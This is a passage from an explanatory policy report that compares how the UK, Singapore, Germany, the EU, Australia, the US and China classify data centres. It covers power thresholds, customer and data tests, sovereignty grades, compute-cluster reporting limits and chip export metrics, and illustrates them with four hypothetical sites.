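3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential service, or other regulated services that the company supplies.
4. The disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in all or any part of the UK.

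The regulator would have to consider whether the customer could find another supplier and whether the customer's own duties already dealt with the risk. It would also have to give the company its reasons and hear the company's reply. The fourth condition is easier to meet than the American test for critical infrastructure, which concerns harm to the whole country, because serious disruption in one city might be enough.

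Suppose Site A, the colocation building used by hospitals and banks, had a rated IT load of 0.8 MW instead of 3 MW. It would fall below the threshold, but its hospital tenants are the sort of operator the 2018 regulations cover, so the health regulator could designate the landlord. The hospitals would struggle to move their machines during an incident, which strengthens the case for designation.

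This route would probably fail if the tenants were all banks, because the 2018 regulations leave out banking. Financial regulators have their own scheme for critical third parties. The word "directly" creates another gap. A hospital may buy its booking system from a software company that rents space at the small site, so the landlord supplies the software company, not the hospital. This route would then not cover the landlord unless the software company were itself a regulated cloud or IT management provider.

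The 2018 regulations also let a regulator designate an individual provider below a threshold if an incident there would probably be seriously disruptive, and the bill's registration rules allow for data centre operators in that position. A data centre operator below the 1 MW line could therefore still be designated.

Under both routes, someone has to discover that a small site is vital, which is the work a megawatt threshold was meant to avoid. Ofcom's register would not help much. The bill requires operators to give their name, registered or principal office, directors and contact details, but not the location, size or customers of their data centres. Ofcom could demand more from the operators it regulates, and ministers may add to the required details. But operators below the threshold would not have to register at all, so Ofcom would probably learn about them from their customers, and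 might not do so before an outage.

### One building, two regulators

The 2018 regulations already cover cloud companies, and the bill would keep them covered under an updated definition. Their regulator is the Information Commission, which also handles data protection. The dividing line for cloud companies is business size, and small companies are exempt.

A company such as Microsoft, which sells cloud computing from data centres that it runs, could therefore answer to Ofcom for the building and to the Information Commission for the service. If a cooling failure stopped the service, the company might have to report it to both regulators. The bill prevents similar overlaps elsewhere. For instance, it leaves telecoms networks under their own law and does not count running a data centre as providing "managed services" (looking after customers' IT systems). As introduced, it has no matching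 exclusion between data centres and cloud computing.

The enterprise threshold adds another uncertainty. A cloud company with a 5 MW building could argue that the building's sole purpose is to serve the company's own undertaking, selling cloud computing, so the 10 MW threshold applies and the building is exempt. Ofcom could reply that the building serves outside customers, so the 1 MW threshold applies. Ofcom's reading fits the purpose of the law much better, because customers would lose their systems in an outage, but the wording is ambiguous. The same question would arise for an AI developer that answers the public's requests from its own small site.

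Singapore has dealt with the overlap by giving one regulator both jobs. In Britain, Lord Birt, a member of the House of Lords, proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, but the government opposed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

### The bill's progress

The bill was still not law at the end of November 2026. In October the Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cybersecurity (Martin, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). On 24 November the Commons considered the Lords' changes and voted 278 to 93 against altering one of them (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*, 2026). On 30 November the government still planned to pass the bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack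 Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

The data centre rules would not take effect when the bill passes, because ministers must first make further regulations to bring them into force. The 1 MW and 10 MW figures come from the November 2025 text and also appear in the March 2026 factsheet. The government proposed another 64 amendments in the Lords, so operators will need to check the final Act.

### Singapore, Germany and the European Union

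Singapore's parliament passed its Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, with support from all MPs. The law creates two licences with different purposes. According to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026), a data centre needs a "foundational digital infrastructure" licence once it reaches 10 MW, and its operator must then plan for cyberattacks, fires, floods and power cuts. Cloud companies need the same licence if their revenue from users in Singapore averages at least S$100 million (about US$78 million) a year over three years. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres meet one of these thresholds.

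The other licence applies from 3 MW, roughly the demand of a large suburban shopping centre, and covers energy efficiency. Operators will have to meet a target for power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, so a perfect score is 1. The government wants to control electricity use because land, water and electricity are scarce in Singapore, and megawatts measure that use directly. The resilience licence uses megawatts only as a proxy, as Britain does.

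Singapore's government justified its resilience licence much as Britain did. Tan Kiat How, the minister in charge, said that many digital services often depend on the same data centre or cloud provider, so a single failure can spread through the economy. CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* describes the 10 MW licence as covering colocation and cloud sites, which suggests that in-house sites may not need it. The maximum fine for most breaches is S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

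The table applies the British and Singaporean lines to the four test sites.

| Site | British duties | Singapore's resilience licence | Singapore's energy licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hospitals and banks, 3 MW | Yes | No | Yes |
| B: AI training, 300 MW | Yes | Only if in-house sites count | Yes |
| C: cloud inference, 80 MW | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: drug company's own cluster, 8 MW | No | No | Yes |

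Site A's result in Singapore is awkward because the building that stores patients' records would have to use electricity efficiently, but this law would not require it to plan for a flood. Singapore could still regulate the hospitals. A higher power threshold also leaves the regulator with fewer than 50 data centres to supervise, which may make each inspection more thorough.

Germany's ordinance on critical infrastructure, the BSI-Kritisverordnung, measures data centres by contracted power. Since 2022 its threshold has been 3.5 MW, down from 5 MW. An official can read the contracted power from a document without inspecting the site, but whether a site qualifies depends on what the contract covers. If it covers only the tenants' equipment, Site A falls 0.5 MW short. If it also covers cooling and other overheads, Site A would need 3.6 to 4.2 MW by Epoch AI's multipliers and would qualify.

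The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, adopted in 2022, sets no megawatt threshold for data centres. It generally covers medium-sized and large companies in listed industries, meaning those with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. The company with twenty small sites, which falls below the British threshold, would probably be covered. Whether Site A was covered would depend on who owned it. A family firm that owned only that building might be too small, while an international chain that bought it would have to comply from the start, even though the site served the same hospitals. Member states can make exceptions to include smaller companies whose failure could seriously affect public safety or health.

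NIS2 also treats in-house sites differently, because its preamble excludes a data centre that a company runs for its own purposes from the meaning of "data centre service", whatever its size. Site D would therefore not count as a data centre, but the drug company would probably come under the directive anyway because it makes medicines, and its duties would extend to the computer systems it uses in its work. The British bill has no such route for Site D, unless a regulator designated the company individually. The EU approach is therefore better at identifying important companies with modest computer rooms, but more likely to miss an important data centre that belongs to a small company.

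### Same megawatts, different machines

At 8 MW, Site D is 2 MW below the British threshold for data centres used solely for their owner's own work. If the drug company began selling spare time on its cluster to a university at weekends, the threshold would drop from 10 MW to 1 MW and all 8 MW would come under Ofcom's oversight, without any change to the building, the chips or the biology models on them.

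This is defensible as a rule about outages, because an outside customer now depends on the site. But it is abrupt, since a customer using 1% of the machines has the same effect as one using 90%. That gives the company a reason to leave spare computers idle. A government worried about theft of the biology models would have had as much reason to inspect Site D before the university arrived.

A regulator also can't tell from a site's power capacity what its machines do. If one 20 MW colocation site were full of ordinary servers that stream films and another were full of AI chips that train models, the British bill would give their operators the same duties because the sites have the same rated IT load. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the training site would hold the equivalent of about 24,000 H100 chips, while the streaming site might hold hardly any. An interruption at the streaming site would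 probably annoy more people. Equal treatment is a reasonable compromise for a regulator concerned with continuity of service, but one looking for dangerous AI development would waste half its inspections on the streaming site.

The link between power and computing also changes from year to year. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient annually. If that continued, the power needed for a fixed amount of computing would fall like this:

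power after *t* years = power today ÷ 1.4ᵗ

Site D's present computing capacity would then need about 4 MW after two years and less than 1 MW after a little over six. By that point, someone could build an equivalent cluster and rent it out without reaching the British threshold. Existing sites would be less likely to fall below the threshold, because rated IT load measures the power available and operators tend to fill any freed space with more machines. Site D would stay at 8 MW and do about eight times as much computing as it does now.

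For ordinary servers, the same trend weakens power as a measure of importance. A hospital that moves its records to machines using half the electricity still depends on them just as much, but its landlord may be able to house them in a smaller building. Ministers could lower the 1 MW threshold to keep up, but each reduction would bring in more small sites of little importance along with the few that matter.

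## Whose data a site holds and whom it serves

Several governments classify a data centre by its customers or their data, whatever its size, because its power capacity does not show whose records it holds. A 0.5 MW server room that holds a country's tax files matters more to its government than a 50 MW site full of holiday photographs. This criterion addresses spying better than the outage test does, but applying it requires knowing who the customers are and what they store there.

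Australia uses the criterion in two ways. Its critical infrastructure law puts duties on companies that hold important data for governments and essential services, and a separate certification scheme determines which companies may host sensitive federal data.

### Australia's "critical data storage or processing asset"

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 sets out this category in section 12F. In the version that the Federal Register of Legislation (2026) shows for 4 June, an asset has to meet four conditions:

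1. A company that provides data storage or processing services owns or operates it.
2. The company uses it "wholly or primarily" to provide a service that relates to "business critical data" for certain customers. These are federal, state and territory governments, public bodies set up by statute, and organisations responsible for other critical infrastructure, such as a hospital with a general intensive care unit.
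3. The company knows that it is using the asset in this way.
4. The asset does not already count as critical infrastructure under another heading of the Act.

Business critical data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people. It also includes information needed to run a critical infrastructure asset, and information about the systems needed to run it, research and development relating to it, and plans for managing its risks and keeping it running.

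Both the customer and the data have to qualify. A gym chain with 30,000 members holds enough personal information but is not a qualifying customer. A foreign ministry is, but secret cables that named few people would not obviously count as business critical data. The definition seems aimed more at essential services and the public's records than at state secrets. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *SOCI Act 2018 for data storage and processing*, the regulator's plain-language summary, omits the data condition for government customers, which makes the category look wider than it is.

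The definition has no megawatt threshold, so a 0.8 MW building full of hospital records could qualify. The Act also covers some systems that organisations run themselves. If a hospital with an intensive care unit keeps business critical data on its own system, that system counts as part of the hospital, provided it is used in connection with the hospital and a hazard affecting it could also affect the hospital. This rule would probably have covered the London server rooms that failed in the 2022 heatwave, which the British 10 MW threshold could miss.

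The Act excludes assets that the federal government owns unless a minister declares them critical or the rules list them, so a private data centre may have duties that a government one holding the same files does not have. The Act also excludes assets abroad, so an Australian hospital's records could leave the category by moving to a server in Singapore, although the patients would be no less exposed.

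### "Wholly or primarily", and knowing it

The classification of Site A, the 3 MW colocation building, depends heavily on the word "primarily". Suppose that hospitals with intensive care units use 1 MW, a major bank uses 0.8 MW and ordinary businesses use the rest. The qualifying customers account for 60% of the power, so the building probably counts. If an online shop replaces the bank, the qualifying share drops to 33% and the building probably doesn't count, though the hospitals depend on it as much as before. Section 12F does not specify whether to measure use by power, floor space or revenue, and these measures could give different answers.

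A large site with one sensitive customer has the opposite problem. If a defence ministry used 5% of Site C, the 80 MW cloud site, the site as a whole would not be "primarily" the ministry's. However, the Act defines "asset" broadly enough to include a single computer, so a hall or set of servers reserved for the ministry could qualify on its own. If the ministry's virtual machines moved between servers shared with other customers, identifying the critical asset would be much harder.

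The knowledge condition protects a landlord from breaking rules it could not have known applied. To make the condition workable, the Act requires an organisation responsible for critical infrastructure to tell its data provider as soon as practicable once it learns that the provider is handling its business critical data. An organisation that fails to take reasonable steps to do so can face a civil penalty. But the duty begins only when the customer notices and covers only its immediate supplier, a gap that the British rules for critical suppliers share.

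Companies within the category must register ownership and operational details, report cyber incidents and keep a written risk management programme. The home affairs minister can also privately declare an asset critical. Secrecy is useful because a public list of sites with sensitive customers would help attackers choose targets.

The government may soon change who is covered. An independent review, which reached Parliament in March 2026, found the law too slow to adapt to emerging technology. *SoCI Act 2.0* (Bloch, Rountree and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government accepted all six of the review's recommendations in principle. In July, the Department of Home Affairs proposed 21 measures in a consultation paper, *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026). They include a new approach to regulating data storage and processing assets, according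 to *Casting a wider net*, by the law firm HWL Ebsworth. The reforms were still proposals in late October, when the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth published *SOCI in space* (2026), so companies still have to apply the definition above.

### Strategic and assured hosting

The Act applies to companies that already have important customers. The Hosting Certification Framework, released in March 2021, applies earlier, when a federal agency chooses a supplier. It covers data centre and cloud companies that host sensitive government data, systems shared across government, or information classified as PROTECTED, the level below SECRET. Its requirements have applied to new contracts since 30 June 2022.

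There are three grades, which the Department of Home Affairs' *Framework overview* explains mainly in terms of ownership and control:

| Grade | What the company accepts | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The government may specify conditions on ownership and control | Agencies with a high-risk profile, or data that needs extra protection |
| Assured | Financial penalties if a change of ownership, control or operations raises the risk | Sensitive data that needs no extra protection, at agencies with a low-risk profile |
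| Uncertified | Minimal protections, with no application needed | Non-sensitive data, or cases that the agency's own risk assessment allows |

Suppose an investor from a hostile state wants to buy a hosting company. If the company is graded strategic, the government could already have set terms that rule the investor out. A company graded assured could go ahead with the sale but would have to help pay for moving the government's data elsewhere. This penalty compensates the government after a bad sale, and may also discourage one if it is large enough relative to the buyer's offer. Strategic companies face higher penalties for transition costs and have to report more. The government may separately examine the sale through foreign-investment screening.

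The Department of Home Affairs' *Service Providers* lists the evidence applicants must provide. Low-risk entities must own most of the company, and the people who control it must make strategic decisions consistent with Australia's interests. The department also checks who owns the land and buildings, who supplies water and backup power, who provides remote support, and who cleans and guards the site. Cleaners matter because they can get physically close to the machines.

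"Low-risk" can include foreign companies. *Three companies added to list of 'Certified Strategic' data centre providers* (Moore, 2021) reported that the Australian arms of Equinix, an American company, and Fujitsu, a Japanese one, had received the top grade. A majority test also allows a higher-risk investor to hold 49%. An investor with a stake that large may be able to appoint directors or block decisions, so the separate check on control is needed.

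A shared building can qualify if the government's part is a separate enclave that has a "discernible perimeter" and is built to the government's security specifications. The grade can then apply to that part alone. Cloud companies must keep their certified services in certified buildings or enclaves. Equinix's certification in 2021 covered eight named sites. Site C could keep its consumer business while the ministry used a separate, walled-off hall.

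The framework depends on officials having time to investigate companies, and they have struggled to keep up. *Data sovereignty scheme backlog hits new high*, an InnovationAus article, reported that more than 40 companies were waiting for approval. The department stopped taking registrations from new applicants on 3 November 2025, pending reform of the scheme. *Government to strengthen security and governance rules for cloud, data hosting platforms* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the department consulted on a revised version of the deed that binds certified companies, but only with companies that already had certificates. A new company with a better building could be shut out of this market for reasons unrelated to its security.

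The two Australian schemes also overlap. A company with a strategic certificate is exempt from the Act's risk management programme because the department treats certification as meeting that requirement. This spares companies some duplicate paperwork, and the certificate covers backup power and disaster planning. But where certification covers only a government enclave, it would be weak evidence that the landlord manages risks well in the hospital's hall next door.

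### The Pentagon's impact levels

The US Defense Department grades information before deciding which clouds may hold it. Its security requirements for cloud providers use four "impact levels", numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because the department merged levels 1 and 3 into the others.

- Level 2 admits information cleared for public release and other unclassified information that needs little protection, such as a public website.
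- Level 4 admits controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the law or government policy protects, such as medical records or some technical drawings.
- Level 5 admits more sensitive controlled information and unclassified "national security systems", such as those used for command or intelligence work.
- Level 6 admits classified information up to SECRET. Top secret material goes to other systems outside this scale.

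An official picks the level based on the harm that exposing or altering the information would do. The provider needs the department's authorisation at that level or higher. A site has no single level, because a company can offer level 2 and level 5 services from the same campus.

Separation becomes stricter as the level rises. At levels 2 and 4, the department's data can be on the same physical servers as a commercial customer's. A program called a hypervisor divides a server into virtual machines, each with its own share of memory and storage, while encryption and network rules stop one customer from reading another's data. At level 4, traffic between the cloud and the department's network must also pass through checkpoints.

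A flaw in the layer that customers share could expose one customer's data to another. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in common processors that could let one program learn what another kept in memory. Level 5 addresses this risk by requiring machines physically separate from those of customers outside the federal government, though other federal agencies may share them. The department can accept an alternative that it judges equally secure, so level 5 does not always mean dedicated servers. Level 6 requires infrastructure dedicated to classified work, in a space approved for it, with cleared staff and a connection to the department's secret network.

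None of this requires a separate building unless physical security requirements call for one. In Site C, the ministry's public web pages could run beside a consumer chatbot, its personnel files could use the same servers behind stronger software barriers, and its intelligence systems could have their own racks across the corridor. An inspector who saw only the building could not tell which arrangement was in use.

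The people who maintain a system can also get past the barriers around it, wherever its servers are. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the expertise to tell whether they were harmful. Microsoft said soon afterwards that it had stopped the practice.

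Separate servers don't provide a separate power supply either. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*, an opinion article from an American think tank, points out that the Pentagon's main cloud programme uses the same commercial power and server infrastructure as industry. A level 5 rack and the consumer rack beside it may therefore stop together if the building loses power. The impact levels still maintain a boundary around the information, so the article overstates its case when it concludes that the boundary between civilian computing and military command has "effectively vanished".

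### Europe's attempts to grade sovereignty

European governments worry about who can give orders to the company that runs a site. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt. A site's location therefore doesn't settle which countries' laws apply to its data, as Veld and Baker's review of foreign-operated data centres also suggests.

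France's SecNumCloud qualification, which the national cybersecurity agency runs, limits any one shareholder from outside the EU to 24% of a provider and all such shareholders together to 39%. These limits are much stricter than Australia's majority test. An American cloud company can usually take part only by licensing its technology to a French-controlled company.

The EU has struggled to agree on a common version. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a draft certification scheme for cloud services in 2020 with three grades: basic, substantial and high. Later drafts reserved the highest grade for providers based in the EU and protected from foreign law. France supported this, but several other governments feared losing American services or provoking a trade dispute. A 2024 draft dropped the ownership rules, and the scheme stalled. The governments disagreed partly about whether a cloud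 service is secure if it resists hackers but has to obey a foreign court.

In October 2025 the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for its own purchasing, with five levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Companies outside the EU have exclusive control |
| 1 | EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce |
| 2 | EU law is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain |
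| 3 | EU companies have substantial influence and foreign control is marginal |
| 4 | The EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies |

Officials assess a service against eight objectives, and the buyer sets a minimum level for each. They then rank the bids that pass by a weighted score:

score = sum of (weight × points earned ÷ points available)

Supply chain has a weight of 20%; strategic control, operations and technology have 15% each; law, data and AI, and security have 10% each; and environmental sustainability has 5%. A provider that scored zero on law and full marks on everything else would get 90%. That score would mislead a ministry mainly worried about foreign court orders, so the minimum levels matter more than the ranking. They also mean that "sovereign" describes what a particular buyer asked for, so two tenders can use the word for different services.

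Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to see what a system is doing, take decisions about it and carry them out. A French company with French shareholders could have legal sovereignty and still be unable to repair its American software without help. Cruzes also argues that control of data and models means little without the electricity, cooling and networks to run them. This is a good objection to using cloud grades to measure a country's strength in AI. It is less relevant to a ministry that just wants its files kept private, which needs the right owner and law far more than it needs a 300 MW campus.

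The Commission intends the Cloud and AI Development Act to address both problems. It announced the plan in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to secure EU-based cloud capacity for the most critical uses. The act is not yet law, and any binding grades in it need the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments. For now, a public body that wants a sovereign cloud has to rely on national schemes and the conditions in its own contracts.

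### China: grades for systems, conditions on money

China's graded protection scheme, which foreigners often call the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, applies to each information system, such as a hospital's patient database or a bank's payment network. The operator works out who would suffer if someone damaged the system, and how badly. The 2020 national standard turns the two answers into a grade from 1 to 5:

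| Who or what would suffer | Ordinary harm | Serious harm | Especially serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people and organisations | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| National security | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Operators register systems at grade 2 and above with the police, and must have those at grade 3 and above tested regularly. The grading is closer to the harm test for critical infrastructure than to a list of customers. Customers still affect the grade of a cloud site, because a cloud platform may not host a system graded higher than itself. If Site C were in China and the cloud company wanted to host a grade 3 hospital database there, it would first need a platform of at least grade 3. The customer specifies the grade in its order, so the provider does not have to guess how important the data is.

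China has reportedly applied a different test to AI chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese-made AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case about projects further along. Reuters cited unnamed sources rather than a published rule, and could not establish whether the guidance applied nationwide.

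This test depends on who funded the site. A privately funded AI campus could keep using Nvidia chips while a smaller one with a modest local grant could not, even if both had the same customers and ran the same models. That makes sense if the purpose is to guarantee buyers for Chinese chipmakers and reduce dependence on American suppliers. But it is a poor way to find the sites where a foreign chip could do the most damage, because a private site may hold far more sensitive work.

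### Sites A, B and C

The table applies three of the schemes to the test sites. It treats Site C's defence ministry as Australian in the first two columns and American in the last.

| Site | Australian Act | Australian hosting grade | US impact level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hospitals and banks, 3 MW | Yes, if they are the main users and the landlord knows | None needed unless a federal agency moves in | None |
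| B: AI training, 300 MW | No | None | None |
| C: consumers and a defence ministry, 80 MW | Probably only the ministry's part | Assured or strategic for the ministry's part, if the data is sensitive | 2, 4, 5 or 6, depending on the data |

The criterion works well for Site A, which a power threshold can miss. A colocation landlord can measure a tenant's electricity and heat but usually has no access to the machines, so it depends on the tenant to say what data they hold. Cloud companies know more, but their customers often encrypt data and pay for a promise that nobody will look at it. Making operators inspect everything they host would create a new way for secrets to leak. Making customers declare what they have, as Australia does, is better, though a customer may be careless and a spy or a criminal will not declare anything.

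Site C's classification could change overnight. If the ministry cancelled its contract, the reserved servers would no longer be sensitive once the company had securely erased them. If the ministry moved a secret project to the consumer side by mistake, the servers there would become sensitive without being labelled so. Governments can handle planned changes through contracts, and Australia's certified companies have to review their certification every year and report relevant changes in advance. But customers can rent cloud services by the hour, so an annual review is too slow to prevent such mistakes. In practice, the safeguard is the technical control that stops ministry staff from opening an account in the wrong place.

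Site B falls entirely outside these definitions. Its developer trains models for itself and may have no government customer. Because developers collect text from the public internet, the training data would almost certainly include personal information about more than 20,000 people, which could satisfy that part of the Australian definition. The site still doesn't qualify because the developer isn't storing the data for a government or a critical service. A separate Australian proposal would cover the site because of its size. According to Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026), data centres with a grid connection above 100 MW would face substantial requirements on energy, water, jobs and community engagement, and developers authorised to train frontier models could also have to meet minimum security expectations.

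### Public data, sensitive model

A model can be more sensitive than the data that went into it, which undermines Site B's position. A database is often roughly as sensitive as its contents, but training turns millions of separate documents into a system that can answer questions, write software or suggest experiments that no single document describes. A thief would gain little by copying the public web pages used for training, whereas the finished weights could be worth billions and could help with a cyberattack. The drug company at Site D might train a biology model entirely on published gene sequences and produce something that a weapons programme would want.

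The 2009 US executive order on classification allowed a compilation of unclassified items to be classified if the combination revealed something new. A trained model resembles such a compilation, though it also learns skills that nobody wrote down. The order covered only information that the government owned, controlled or produced, or that others produced for it, so it would not normally apply to a private developer's weights.

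A government could treat dangerous weights as sensitive data regardless of who owns them. Officials would then need to test what a model can do, since knowing the developer's customers would not help much. Present rules can give stronger protection to the less valuable asset. If the Pentagon hired Site B's developer to adapt a model using secret reports, the servers used would need Impact Level 6 protection, while the original model, with almost all the same abilities, could stay on the developer's ordinary cluster with no impact level.

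## Computing power as the dividing line

What a site's machines do can't be inferred from its megawatts, so a regulator looking for AI development would do better to measure how fast the machines can calculate. The United States has done this for whole clusters and for individual chips. An official needs little more than the number of chips and the manufacturer's specifications. But one chip can have several published speeds, and whether some sites count depends on which speed the regulator uses.

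### The cluster definition of 2023

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster", including its location and total computing power. Commerce was to write a technical definition, and an interim one applied until then. In the order's text, as the Federal Register (2023) prints it, a cluster is a set of machines that meets three conditions:

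1. The machines are physically together in a single data centre.
2. Data centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connects them "transitively".
3. They have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The cluster definition did not explain what a single data centre was, so a campus of six buildings might have counted as one or as six. "Transitively" means that links can pass through other machines. If server 1 connects to server 2, and server 2 to server 3, all three belong to the cluster. AI clusters easily exceed the 100 Gbit/s threshold, since each chip in a typical H100 server has its own 400 Gbit/s link. The threshold mainly excludes machines that are in the same building but not connected well enough to train a model together.

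The theoretical maximum is the sum of the peak speeds of all the chips, regardless of how they are used. A site that only answered users' requests would therefore still count if its chips could reach 10²⁰ in training.

The order also required reports on models, generally those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The two numbers fit together:

time = operations ÷ speed = 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

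Real training runs are slower. Meta reported that its training of Llama 3, a large model released in 2024, achieved between 38% and 43% of its chips' peak speed. At 40%, a cluster exactly at the threshold would need about 29 days. With a list of clusters above the threshold, officials would have known before training began where someone could produce a reportable model within weeks.

### The four sites at 10²⁰

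An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so dividing a site's rated IT load by 1.4 kW gives the number of H100s it could hold. Each H100 can perform at most 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers.

| Site | H100s | Peak, 16-bit (FLOP/s) | Peak, 8-bit (FLOP/s) | Time for 10²⁶ operations at 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
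| A: hospitals and banks, 3 MW | None | Negligible | Negligible | – |
| B: AI training, 300 MW | 214,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 5.5 days |
| C: cloud inference, 80 MW | 57,000 | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 20 days |
| D: drug company's own cluster, 8 MW | 5,700 | 5.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 205 days |

Site B is above the threshold in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Site C is below it in 16-bit and above it in 8-bit, and the order did not specify which to use. The same ambiguity affected a real data centre. When xAI opened Colossus 1 in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, its peak was 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, just under the threshold, and almost double the threshold in 8-bit.

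The words "for training AI" could be read to mean that the threshold counts operations at the precision developers use for training. In 2023 that was mostly 16-bit, but in December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described training its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers. On that reading, Site C could have crossed the threshold with no change to its hardware, because developers had learned to train with shorter numbers.

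Site D is at least nine times too slow to count as a large cluster. But the order set a much lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and Site D could perform that many in about five hours at its 16-bit peak. The drug company might therefore have had to report a model even though its cluster was missing from the list officials would have used to check such reports.

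### Commerce's proposed revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, surveyed AI developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but changed many of the other criteria.

The proposal would have raised the speed that links had to exceed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which would have excluded clusters built with the 200 Gbit/s links of a few years earlier. It would also have removed the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so two buildings with a fast enough connection could have counted as one cluster.

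BIS also specified how to count operations. Many AI chips can skip multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed that this allows, but BIS excluded that gain. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which BIS counted as two operations, as the industry usually does. The table shows how many H100s it takes to reach 10²⁰ under different conventions.

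| Counting method | H100s needed | Rated IT load |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 25,000 | 35 MW |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 51,000 | 71 MW |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 101,000 | 141 MW |
| 16-bit, without sparsity, multiply-and-add as one operation | 202,000 | 283 MW |

BIS's choices ruled out the top and bottom rows but did not settle whether to use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Site C, at 80 MW, falls between the two remaining rows.

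Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any cluster or training run above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions on topics such as security, ownership of the model weights and safety test results. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that the survey would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Even if only a few companies had shared that work, the burden would have been small for firms spending billions on chips.

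It remained unclear who "possessed" a rented cluster. For example, SpaceX could report the machines at Colossus 1, but only Anthropic could answer questions about the models.

Commerce's reporting rule was still a proposal when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finished it. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policy, lists the order as defunct.

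### Scoring a chip

American export controls avoid the ambiguity over bit length with a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives about the same result. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. A multiply-and-add counts as two operations, and speed gains from sparsity do not count.

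BIS adopted this approach after its first attempt proved easy to design around. The October 2022 controls covered chips that combined high processing performance with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it in China. In October 2023 BIS switched to simpler criteria, TPP and "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Without the density criterion, a buyer could avoid the controls by combining many small chips, each with a low TPP.

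| Category | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a, the most powerful chips | TPP of at least 4,800; or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, the next most powerful | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 |

The H100 has over three times the TPP needed for the top category. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,300, which also put it in that category, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. BIS left other consumer chips out of the lower category unless the manufacturer designed or marketed them for data centres.

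Nvidia also made the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, just below the relevant thresholds. Its memory could deliver data faster than the H100's, which matters greatly for inference because memory speed often limits how fast chips can run. TPP doesn't capture this advantage because it measures only arithmetic. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

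Exporting a chip above these thresholds to certain destinations requires a licence, which may be granted. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. A chip can qualify if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both criteria. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States. The cap therefore rises with American demand without officials having to update it.

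### From chips to countries

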